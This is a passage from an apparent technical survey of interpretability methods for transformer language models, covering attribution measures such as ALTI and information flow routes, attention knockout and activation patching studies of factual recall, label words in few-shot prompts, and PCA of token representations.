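| Vector lengths with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's equal split thus overstates the mixing in these models more than twofold. The ratio also depends on depth. It was 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large.

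Modest mixing in each layer can accumulate. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of a position's own vector, about 8% would have stayed at that position through all 12 layers. Under rollout's assumption, the same calculation gives 0.03%. Brunner and colleagues found a median of 10.7% after the last layer, but its closeness to 8% is probably a coincidence, because they found only 30.6% after the first layer, compared with 81.2% in this calculation. Brunner and colleagues' gradient-based measure includes the feed-forward block and each token's effect on the attention weights, which Kobayashi and colleagues leave out.

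### ALTI and proximity to the sum

Length ignores direction, so a long vector that points away from the output and that other vectors cancel still scores as a large contribution. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, add two empirical reasons for concern. Token representations in BERT-like models tend to point in similar directions, while the transformed vectors that make them up are spread out, especially in the early layers, so direction carries information that length doesn't capture. A few coordinates also have very large values, which dominate the Euclidean norm because it squares them.

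Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), scores each vector by how close it is to the sum. Distances are in the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. In the notation of Ferrando and Voita, for $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$,

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

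In the earlier example, $y = (3,1)$ is the sum of $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and its $L_1$ norm is 4. The first vector is at a distance of 1 from $y$, so its proximity is $4 - 1 = 3$. The second is at a distance of 3, so its proximity is $4 - 3 = 1$. Their shares are therefore .75 and .25.

Before the cut-off at zero, proximity is a sum with one term per coordinate. The term is positive when the vector's value has the same sign as the result's and is no larger in magnitude, and negative when the signs differ. If the value has the same sign but overshoots the result, the term shrinks as the overshoot grows and eventually turns negative.

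Cancellation can therefore leave the shares undefined. Let $y = (1,1)$ be the sum of $(5,0)$ and $(-4,1)$. The $L_1$ norm of $y$ is 2, and both vectors are at an $L_1$ distance of 5 from $y$, so both proximities are zero and each share is zero divided by zero. Ferrando and Voita give no rule for this case, so anyone implementing the method has to choose one. Replacing each zero proximity with the same small positive number gives the two vectors equal shares, while adding a small number to the denominator alone gives both a share of zero. Under the second rule, a traced route would end at this point. Measuring contributions by Euclidean length avoids the undefined shares, but gives contributions of 5 and 4.1 to a sum whose length is only 1.4.

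The $L_1$ norm also makes the scores depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating all the vectors in the $(3,1)$ example by 45 degrees preserves their Euclidean lengths and the angles between them, but changes the shares to 1 and 0. The norm also only partly solves the problem of extreme coordinates. Sun and colleagues measured a peak of 2,622 and a median of 0.2 in LLaMA2-7B. If the other 4,095 coordinates were all at the median, the peak would account for almost all of the squared Euclidean length and still for about 76% of the $L_1$ norm.

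ALTI combines layers as rollout does, by multiplying their matrices of shares. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on BERT classifiers by removing the highest-ranked tokens, up to half of the text, and averaging the drop in the probability of the predicted class. They compared it with GlobEnc, which also multiplies matrices across layers but fills them with Euclidean lengths, and with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual one.

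| Average drop in probability (higher is better) | SST-2, film reviews | Yelp, business reviews | IMDB, film reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | .074 | .076 | .090 | .108 |
| GlobEnc | .174 | .118 | .207 | .251 |
| Integrated gradients | .223 | .111 | .214 | .315 |
| ALTI | .317 | .255 | .308 | .372 |

Using vector lengths instead of attention weights improves on rollout on all four datasets, and ALTI improves on GlobEnc by a further .10 to .14. Most of ALTI's gain over GlobEnc probably comes from using proximity instead of length, although GlobEnc, unlike ALTI, includes the normalization after the feed-forward block. In the reverse test, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens, ALTI again comes first or ties for first on all four datasets.

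A method that works well for the whole model may work poorly for a single layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested individual layers on sentences in which one known word decides the form of a masked verb, determiner or reflexive pronoun. It found that vector lengths within the attention block identified this word much better than raw weights did. Adding the residual connection and normalization made the scores so much worse that BERT would seem not to use the word at all. ALTI's matrices also did poorly before they were multiplied across layers. Since BERT nearly always chose the right form, these scores must understate the word's influence, probably because the residual term makes up most of the total and leaves little for any other token, however decisive.

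The same paper proposes Value Zeroing, which avoids decomposition. For each source token, it sets the token's value vector to zero in all heads of a layer, leaves the queries and keys unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new output vectors. The recomputation includes the feed-forward block, so the score covers the entire layer. Value Zeroing ranked the decisive word higher than the other layer-level measures did, but it requires recomputing the layer once for every source token.

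### Extracting information flow routes

An importance score for each edge makes it possible to cut the graph of a whole model down to the edges that matter for one prediction. Ferrando and Voita do this from the top down:

1. Run the model once and store its activations.
2. Start at the last representation of the position that makes the prediction.
3. Compute the importance of every edge that enters this node, using the proximity formula.
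4. Keep the edges whose importance is above a threshold $\tau$, along with the nodes they come from.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each new node until no nodes are left.

The edges are those of the layer graph described earlier, and a source token's importance is the sum of its importances over the heads.

This example traces "the key to the cabinets" through a two-layer model, with invented importances and a threshold of .04. At the top node for "cabinets", the feed-forward edge has an importance of .30 and the residual edge .70, so both stay. One step down, the vectors that enter the attention node are the residual (.65), "to" (.28), "key" (.03) and the rest (.04 in total), so only the residual and "to" stay. The search then moves to the node for "to" after layer 1, where an attention head brought in "key" with an importance of .35. The extracted graph therefore includes a route from "key"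 to "cabinets" through "to", even though it omits the direct edge in layer 2.

The threshold applies to each edge separately. At a threshold of .03, a route of six edges with an importance of .05 each survives, although the product of those importances is about .00000002. The graph therefore includes routes that are strong enough at every step, but it doesn't rank whole routes. Small contributions can also disappear when they are spread across several heads. In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita dropped each head's edges below $\tau$ before summing over heads, so a token with an importance of .02 in each of three heads would be dropped at the same threshold of .03. They report no significant difference between this order and the simpler order of summing first.

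Feed-forward blocks generally score higher than attention heads because the method treats each feed-forward block as one vector in the sum but splits each attention block into dozens or hundreds of smaller ones. The difference between a head's score and a feed-forward block's therefore partly reflects how finely the method splits each block. Ferrando and Voita suggest that one could set separate thresholds for heads and feed-forward blocks.

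### Routes compared with patching circuits

Researchers had already mapped circuits in GPT-2 Small for two tasks, so Ferrando and Voita could compare their routes with those circuits. The mapping used activation patching, which replaces internal activations with ones from a contrasting prompt. In the indirect object task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32.

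Ferrando and Voita extracted routes at a threshold of .03 over many prompts and recorded how often each attention head appeared. On the indirect object task, the heads of the known circuit made up a large part of the routes. Several other heads appeared in nearly every prompt without belonging to the circuit. They then extracted routes for contrast prompts with three names, none repeated, and took the difference in frequencies between the two sets. The extra heads dropped out, which indicates that they perform general functions that any such sentence requires, such as attending to the previous token.

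On the greater-than task, the known heads were again among the most important, along with many others. A contrast prompt ending in the year "01" hardly changed which heads appeared, while one ending in "00" reduced the importance of the task's heads. Ferrando and Voita explain this by noting that a number after "01" still has to be larger than 01.

These results show overlap, but not that the extracted routes are sufficient for the prediction. Testing sufficiency would require removing everything outside the routes and checking whether GPT-2 Small still answers correctly. Having many extra heads also makes overlap easier to achieve. The strongest evidence that the scores reflect the task is that the generic heads cancel out when the two kinds of prompt are compared, while the circuit's heads remain.

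Extracting the routes for 50 indirect object prompts took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes on a single GPU for ACDC, an automated circuit search that tests edges by patching. Ferrando and Voita took the ACDC figure from its paper, so the ratio of roughly 100 does not come from timing both methods on the same machine. Extracting routes is faster because it needs only one forward pass, while patching needs a new one for every intervention. Facebook Research's *LLM Transparency Tool* uses this speed to let users enter a text, adjust the threshold and click on an edge to see which tokens the head behind it promotes or suppresses.

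### What routes look like in Llama 2

Routes need no contrast prompts, so Ferrando and Voita could apply them to ordinary text. When they ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text, the heads that take most of their input from the previous token were nearly always the most important heads in their layers. Other heads merge the pieces of a split word, and these are active on the later pieces but almost inactive on the first.

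Some heads matter in only one domain. The most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring on general web text, and other heads were important for code and for languages other than English. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but each also had a few of its own.

The first full stop in a text passes through most of the layers almost unchanged, and every attention head and feed-forward block outside the first and last few layers has near-zero importance for it. Up to the last three layers, later tokens attend to it much as they attend to the BOS token. This also happens when the full stop does not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the same position in LLaMA2-7B, which could explain the near-zero importance. When a vector contains values in the thousands, any ordinary update is tiny next to the sum, so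 its proximity score is close to zero. The low importance may therefore reflect the scale of the vector more than the usefulness of the updates.

### InTraVisTo

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, present an interactive tool that draws information flow as a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band shows the size of a flow. It computes the attention block's share of a representation from two vector lengths:

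$$p_{\mathrm{att}} = \frac{\lVert \delta_{\mathrm{att}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta_{\mathrm{att}} \rVert_2 + \lVert x \rVert_2}$$

Here $\delta_{\mathrm{att}}$ is the attention block's update and $x$ is the vector already in the residual stream. An update of length 3 added to a vector of length 9 gets a share of 0.25. A similar ratio gives the feed-forward block's share. The calculation starts at the output and passes flow down layer by layer. It divides the attention block's share among the source tokens in proportion to their attention weights, averaged over heads.

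At the token level, this amounts to rollout with a measured residual share instead of one half. It corrects the assumption that Kobayashi and colleagues found least accurate, but a [SEP]-like token with a large weight and a tiny value vector would still receive a wide band. The user can also scale the flows by the similarity between two vectors' predictions, which the tool obtains by converting each vector into probabilities over the vocabulary.

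Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a mistake by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Asked to reverse the digits of 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. Decoding the feed-forward output near layer 29 showed the correct digit, 8, but it did not reach the final output. In the flow diagram, this feed-forward block carried 1.7% of the flow, while the other contributions at that layer carried at least 1.8%.

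A difference of a tenth of a percentage point is weak evidence for why the digit was lost. The tool also lets users replace part of a vector with another token's embedding. When Brunello and colleagues inserted the embedding for 8, the model wrote 432348313, which corrected the order but added a 3 at the end. This result is clearer evidence than the flow percentages that this position can influence the choice of digit.

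### Through the feed-forward blocks

ALTI and the length-based measures cover only the attention block, and information flow routes treat the feed-forward output as one vector without dividing it among tokens. Dividing it is difficult because the feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function. If a neuron's input is the sum of parts from several tokens, its output is generally not the sum of what each part would produce alone.

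DecompX, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the activation function $g$ at each neuron with a line through the origin. For an input $z$, the line's slope is $g(z)/z$. DecompX multiplies each token's part of $z$ by this slope, so the parts add up to the neuron's actual output. It carries a separate vector for each token from layer to layer and through the classifier, without reducing the vectors to scores and multiplying the score matrices. Each token gets a positive or negative contribution to each class. In tests on text classifiers, DecompX outperformed ALTI, GlobEnc and gradient-based methods.

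Replacing the activation function with a straight line makes the tokens' contributions add up to the neuron's output, but it can hide interactions between tokens. Take a ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one token contributes 3 to the input and another contributes −2. The input is 1, the slope is 1, and the tokens are assigned 3 and −2. If the first instead contributes 2 and the second −3, the input is −1, the output is 0, and both tokens are assigned zero. Without the second token, the neuron would have output 2, but the decomposition misses this effect because it assigns that token zero.

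AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that starts with the score of one output and distributes it backward, layer by layer, to the model's input. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to the amount it added to the sum.

Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the tokens. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The weights' half continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can receive credit for directing attention as well as for supplying content. Decompositions that hold the attention weights fixed cannot credit a token for directing attention. The equal split is a convention, like rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection. AttnLRP needs one backward pass for each output it explains, which makes it practical for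 large language models.

### Attribution graphs

Knowing that a feed-forward block contributed to a prediction reveals little about what the block computed. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replace the blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that is easier to interpret. They train it to imitate the blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any one token. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers name each feature after what the texts that activate it have in common.

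The transcoder does not match the original blocks exactly, so for a given prompt the team adds an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's output. They also hold the attention weights and normalization scales at their original values. The combined model then reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly.

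With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a sum, like the output of an attention block. Each active feature in a lower layer contributes its activation times a constant. The token embeddings and error terms also contribute. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph, and the team removes the weak ones before reading the graph. In one well-known example, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Dallas" contribute to features for "Texas", which combine with features related to capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

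The error terms, which are the unexplained remainder, influence the features above them, but the graph doesn't show where they come from, so a route that reaches an error term ends there. Without the error terms, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are not a random sample.

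In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library for building attribution graphs on open models such as Gemma-2-2B, which let other groups use the method.

The fixed attention weights are a second gap. A graph can show that a "Texas" feature reached the last position but not why a head attended to the place it came from. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues took up this problem later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If the query and the key are both sums of feature contributions, their dot product, the attention score, splits into one term for each pair of features:

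$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \sum_b q_i^{(a)} \cdot k_j^{(b)}$$

A large term indicates that a feature at the reading position and a feature at the source position together raised the score. Softmax makes the attention weight also depend on the scores of all the other positions, so the feature pairs behind one score explain only part of why the head attended where it did.

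## Testing a traced route by intervention

A trace from a single forward pass divides up the vectors that the model computed on one input, but it does not show what the model would have computed if one part were missing. Suppose a trace of "the key to the cabinets" finds a strong route from "key" through "to" to "cabinets". The model may predict a singular verb because of the information that arrives along this route. But if the same information also reaches "cabinets" by another path, the model could do without the route, and the trace would look the same. A trace is therefore a hypothesis about what the output depends on. To test it, a researcher must change something inside the model, run the rest of the computation, and compare the outputs.

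### Knockout, ablation and patching

Attention knockout removes edges between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, use the same device that hides later tokens in a causal model. They add $-\infty$ to an attention score before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. The procedure has five steps:

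1. Run the model normally and record the probability $p$ of its answer.
2. Choose the position that reads, the positions it may no longer read, and a window of consecutive layers.
3. Block these edges in every head of every layer in the window.
4. Run the model again and record the new probability $p'$ of the same answer.
5. Compute the relative change, $(p'-p)/p$, then move the window up a layer and repeat.

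A fall from .50 to .20 is a relative change of −60%. Blocking attention across a window of layers makes it less likely that the information gets through anyway. If a researcher stopped "cabinets" from attending to "to" in layer 20 alone, the information could already have reached "cabinets" in layer 19.

Blocking a score before the softmax also changes the other weights, because the weights must add up to 1. If a position has weights of .6, .3 and .1 on three sources, blocking the first source raises the other two weights to .75 and .25. But Value Zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged in the layer it modifies.

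Ablation removes a component's output instead of an edge. The researcher replaces the output of a head or a feed-forward block with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how this changes the answer's probability or some property of a later vector.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In causal tracing, a version that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, the clean run uses the normal prompt. The corrupted run adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, so that the model loses the answer. A third run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single activation to its clean value. The measure is the indirect effect on the correct token $o$:

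$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\mathrm{restored}}(o) - P_{\mathrm{corrupted}}(o)$$

If the corrupted run gives the answer a probability of .05 and the restored run gives it .35, the indirect effect is .30. This tests whether restoring the activation is enough to bring the answer back. To test whether the model needs the activation, researchers also patch in the other direction, replacing it in the clean run with one from a contrasting prompt and measuring how far the answer's probability falls.

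### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose correct continuation is "Apple". They used 1,209 prompts for a 48-layer GPT-2 and 1,199 for the 28-layer GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly. They then blocked attention from the last position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, which express the relation, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

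Blocking the subject tokens lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation thus reaches the last position before information about the subject. This order held whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later.

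In a further test on GPT-2, the last position could read only one subject token. The prediction usually held if that token was the subject's last ("Music"), but with any other token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. Under a causal mask, only the last subject token can read the entire subject.

Geva and colleagues examined what happens at "Music" before its information reaches the last position. They converted the vector at "Music" into vocabulary scores, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share came close to 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing the feed-forward updates at this position for ten consecutive early layers reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, whereas zeroing the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 therefore supply most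 of the associations with the subject.

The answer usually appears when the last position attends to the subject. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block wrote an update to the last position whose top-scoring token was the model's final answer. This extraction rate fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it could not attend to the other tokens. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000 among some 50,000 tokens, so the attention blocks were not simply copying a ready answer. Geva and colleagues also gave the attention blocks early-layer versions of the subject's vectors, which lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%.

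The knockout results show at which layers the last position depends on each source. What the vectors contain is less certain, because the evidence comes from projecting intermediate vectors onto the output vocabulary, which is only approximate in early layers. For almost a third of the prompts, the answer was not the top-ranked token in any attention update.

### What newer models confirm and change

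Later work has mostly confirmed the timing. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied attention knockout to English and non-English prompts and found the large drops for both subject and relation in layers 10 to 20. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found that Mamba models, which replace standard attention with a running state, also fail to produce the answer when the last token cannot receive information from the subject in late-intermediate layers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers and again found that feed-forward blocks matter at the subject in early layers and attention matters at the last token in middle layers.

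Models differ more in which blocks supply the facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the last subject token generally had the largest effect. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

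They then restored the subject's vector but, in the layers where the effects were most concentrated, held one type of block at its corrupted output. If the information has to pass through those blocks, the indirect effect should shrink.

| Model | Reduction with attention held | Reduction with feed-forward held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
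| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In the two Qwen-based models, restoring attention helps but corrupting it does little harm. Choe and colleagues attribute this to alternative paths around the corrupted blocks. When they zeroed attention outputs over five consecutive layers, the early layers did matter in these models. They conclude that Qwen stores a substantial part of its facts in early attention. Their table also shows that the Qwen models depend heavily on feed-forward blocks, so early attention seems to supplement those blocks as a source of facts. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the zeroing test, so the difference does not follow model families exactly.

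A model retrieves facts stated in the prompt by a different route from facts learned in training. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tested facts of the first kind and found that the model drew its answer from the position where the text stated the value, while the subject's position held no copy. The enriched subject vector of Geva and colleagues is therefore specific to recall from the model's weights.

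Information can flow strongly from the subject even when the answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the length of the vectors that subject tokens contribute to the last position in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, these vectors were long both for correct answers and for false answers that draw on associations with the subject, and shorter for false answers unconnected to the subject. This measurement traces the flow without intervening on it, but the layers where the flow appears agree with the knockout results.

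### Label words in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt contains solved examples, such as "Review: a dull film. Sentiment: Negative", followed by a new case to label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that information about each example gathers at its label word (here, "Negative") in the lower layers, then passes to the last position in the upper layers.

The idea came from a trace that multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, summed the products over heads and took the absolute value as the score. In the lower layers, scores were high for edges from the example text to the label words. In the upper layers, edges from the label words to the last position dominated.

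To test the first half of the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention weights from label words to all preceding words in five layers. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification tasks, with one example per class, 1,000 test inputs and five random seeds. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same ("label loyalty") and how much the five most probable words overlapped with the original five ("word loyalty"). Isolating the label words in the first five layers changed the predictions substantially. Doing so in the last five layers, or isolating other words chosen at random, had little effect. The pattern also held in LLaMA-33B on film reviews with the labels replaced by "A" and "B", so it doesn't depend on the labels having a suitable meaning.

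This intervention does not test the second half of the hypothesis, because it never stops the last position from reading the label words. For that half, Wang and colleagues first report that in deep layers, the last position's attention to each label word predicts the chosen label with an area under the ROC curve of about .8, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This correlation would also arise if the model had selected a label before attending to the matching word.

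### Removing cached keys and values

Their compression experiment tests the second half more directly. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of every earlier position at every layer to avoid recomputing them. Deleting a stored entry prevents all later tokens from reading that position at that layer, much as a knockout does. If information has gathered in a few positions, the model should still work when all other entries are deleted.

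Wang and colleagues computed the examples' token representations once and kept only those at the label words and at formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". In one control, they replaced the label-word representations with those of an equal number of randomly chosen other words, and they also reported the best result from 20 such random sets. In another, they put the label and formatting words in the prompt as text, without the rest of the examples.

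| What remains of the examples | Label loyalty, GPT2-XL | Accuracy, GPT2-XL | Label loyalty, GPT-J | Accuracy, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 51.9% | 100% | 56.8% |
| Label and formatting words, representations | 79.5% | 45.0% | 89.1% | 55.6% |
| Label and formatting words, text only | 51.1% | 38.8% | 53.5% | 40.8% |
| Random and formatting words, representations | 49.0% | 40.0% | 49.0% | 31.5% |
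| The same, best of 20 sets | 57.5% | 41.7% | 71.1% | 52.3% |

The text-only control is the most important comparison here because it uses the same words. The gap of 28 to 36 points in label loyalty must therefore come from the information about the examples in the label words' representations. But other positions matter too. Keeping the label words without the formatting words did not work, and in GPT-J the best random set came within about three points of the label words' accuracy. Loyalty is more informative than accuracy here, because accuracy is a weak measure when the full prompt reaches only 52% to 57%.

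Methods for saving memory apply the same kind of deletion to long texts. PyramidKV, which Cai and colleagues published in 2024, keeps progressively fewer cache entries in higher layers, on the assumption that information concentrates in fewer positions with depth. They reported that it matched the full cache on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, with 12% of the entries. CAKE, a method from 2025, uses each layer's measured attention patterns to decide how many entries to keep there, so the number need not shrink steadily with depth.

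A model may perform well after such deletions because information had already gathered in the entries that remain, or because the task didn't need the deleted entries. When a question concerns one paragraph of a long document, the model can lose most of the other entries at any layer without harm, whether or not their information has moved. A benchmark score cannot distinguish these explanations, but a control like the text-only prompt can, because it supplies the retained words without the context they could have absorbed.

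### How interventions can mislead

The prompt that supplies the replacement activations determines which parts of a task patching can detect. For the greater-than task, in which the model must choose a number above 32, the study that mapped the circuit used a contrast prompt ending in "01". Ferrando and Voita call patching fragile because their traces singled out the task's heads only with a prompt ending in "00". However, they compared how often heads appear in traces and did not repeat the patching with "00". Patching in activations from "01" can identify heads that carry the starting year, because the model should then begin to treat 17 as a valid ending, which is too low after 32, but it misses heads that perform the comparison in the same way for both years.

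Later components can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. If a head adds 2.0 to the score of the correct answer, and removing it leads a later head to add 1.5 more than before, the score falls by only 0.5 and the first head looks unimportant. The circuit for the indirect object task contains such backup heads, which copy the right name more strongly once the main heads are removed. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, cite self-repair as one reason to use information flow routes instead of ablation when comparing 40 training snapshots of the model OLMo-7B. Tracing avoids the problem because it removes nothing, but for the same reason it can't show that the heads it finds are necessary.

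Interventions can also put a model into states that it never reaches on its own. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position lowers the answer's probability considerably, whatever token is there. When the first position was left unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. This is probably because the first position serves as an attention sink. Blocking it makes the softmax shift a large weight onto tokens that would normally receive almost none. If so, part of the drop comes from this disturbance rather than from missing information.

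In his main experiment, a more extreme case, Jumle recorded how a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changes the late-layer vectors of two Qwen3.5 models, averaged the change, and added it to the vectors in a new conversation. At double strength, 86% to 89% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, and most of these just repeated a word such as "Pepper". No more than 15% of replies used the fact correctly at any strength, compared with 96% to 98% when it was in the prompt. A patching study that measured only the probability of "Pepper" could have counted the repetition as successful recall.

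Tests of single edges can miss redundant routes. If two routes carry the same information and either is enough, removing one at a time changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run makes both appear important. The results for attention in Qwen fit this pattern. Geva and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2, where blocking the relation tokens in one layer at a time made no significant difference, but blocking them in windows of nine layers produced the drops of 35% to 45%. Testing every pair of edges quickly becomes impractical, since the five-token graph of the smallest GPT-2, with 2,340 edges, has about 2.7 million pairs. Testing windows of layers is a workable compromise, but it shows less precisely at which depth information moves.

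Some newer architectures limit where knockout can be used. The Qwen3.5 models that Jumle used mix full attention with Gated DeltaNet blocks, which merge earlier tokens into a running state. These blocks have no softmax scores to mask, so knockout as described above works only in the full-attention blocks.

### Small models with a known flow

In large models, nobody knows the correct flow in advance, so a misleading test is hard to recognize. Researchers can check a test on small models trained on artificial tasks, where the correct flow is known. In the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, the task determines which opener a closing bracket has to read, and blocking the edge between the two did far more damage than blocking a random edge.

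*InfoFlow* derives the expected flow from the task. Each position starts with an information set that contains only itself. When a head at one position attends mainly to another, the first position can add the other's set to its own. In "the key to the cabinets", if "to" attends to "key" in layer 1, its set can become {key, to}. If "cabinets" then attends to "to" in layer 2, its set can become {key, to, cabinets}. A head can also collect from all positions, or from a fixed list of positions regardless of their content.

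One of its experiments trains a single-head model to add the first three of ten inputs. The trained head puts a weight of 1/3 on each of these positions and none on the others. Knowing this, we can calculate how different ways of blocking position 1 should change the output. Take the inputs .1, .2 and .6, and assume that the output layer multiplies the head's average by 3 to get the sum, .9. Setting the first weight to zero after the softmax gives .8, the correct sum without the first input. Blocking the score before the softmax raises the other two weights to 1/2, so the output rises to 1.2 even though the blocked input contributed a positive amount.

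A larger experiment tests a prediction about how many heads the model needs. The task has $D$ rules for scoring pairs of tokens, and the model must find the best pair under each rule and add up those pairs' scores. In the predicted solution, each token finds its best partner in the first layer, and a classification token picks the best pair in the second. A head can efficiently retrieve only the token with its highest attention score, so each layer needs $D$ heads. For every $D$ from 2 to 6, models with $D$ heads in both layers reached a normalized error of around $10^{-5}$. Models with one head fewer in either layer had errors of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$.

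This agrees with the prediction, but the experiment trained a new model for each number of heads instead of blocking edges in a trained one, so the models could need $D$ heads for another reason. In separate tests on two-layer models, the token with the highest attention score could be recovered from the reader's vector after the first layer, with an error as low as 8% of that in an untrained model. This is evidence that the vector contains that information, but not that the second layer uses it.

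Knowing the task is not enough to know how information flows through a model, because the model may fail to learn the task. If it fails, there is no correct route for a knockout to reveal. For example, when the target depended on the best combination of three tokens, two-layer models of all three sizes tested had a normalized error above .85 for sequences of 16 tokens, and the error approached 1 beyond 32 tokens.

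## Projecting token representations onto principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of token representations differs most, whereas the methods described so far follow influence from one vector to another. Researchers use PCA to measure compression, meaning how much of the variance is concentrated in a few directions, and to plot vectors with thousands of coordinates in two or three dimensions.

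### The procedure

1. Choose the layers and token positions, run the model on a set of texts and store the vectors.
2. Stack the vectors as rows of a matrix $X$, which then has as many columns as the model is wide.
3. Centre the matrix by subtracting the mean row from every row. Call the result $X_c$.
4. Decide whether to rescale. Scaling each row to length 1 comes before centring, while dividing each column by its standard deviation comes after it.
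5. Compute the singular value decomposition, $X_c = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, in descending order of their singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$
6. Multiply $X_c$ by the first $k$ columns of $V$, which gives each vector $k$ coordinates.
7. Report the share of the variance that each component explains:

$$r_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

*Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) describes the data as an ellipsoid whose axes are the principal components, with the singular values giving the spread along each axis. The cumulative explained variance is the sum of the first $k$ components' shares of the total variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts the components needed to reach a threshold such as 98% and treats this count as the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. Matrix-based entropy, covered in a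 later section, summarizes the same shares in one number.

*PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) explains that centring the data makes SVD give the same directions as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Centring also reduces the number of dimensions the rows can span by one, from five to four for a five-token prompt.

### A worked example

Take the points (2,1), (1,2), (−2,−1) and (−1,−2). Their mean is (0,0), so they are already centred, and

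$$X_c^\top X_c = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 \\ 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix, 18 and 2, are the squared singular values. The first belongs to the direction (1,1) and the second to (1,−1). The first component therefore explains 18/20, or 90%, of the variance.

| Point | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 2.12 | .71 |
| (1,2) | 2.12 | −.71 |
| (−2,−1) | −2.12 | −.71 |
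| (−1,−2) | −2.12 | .71 |

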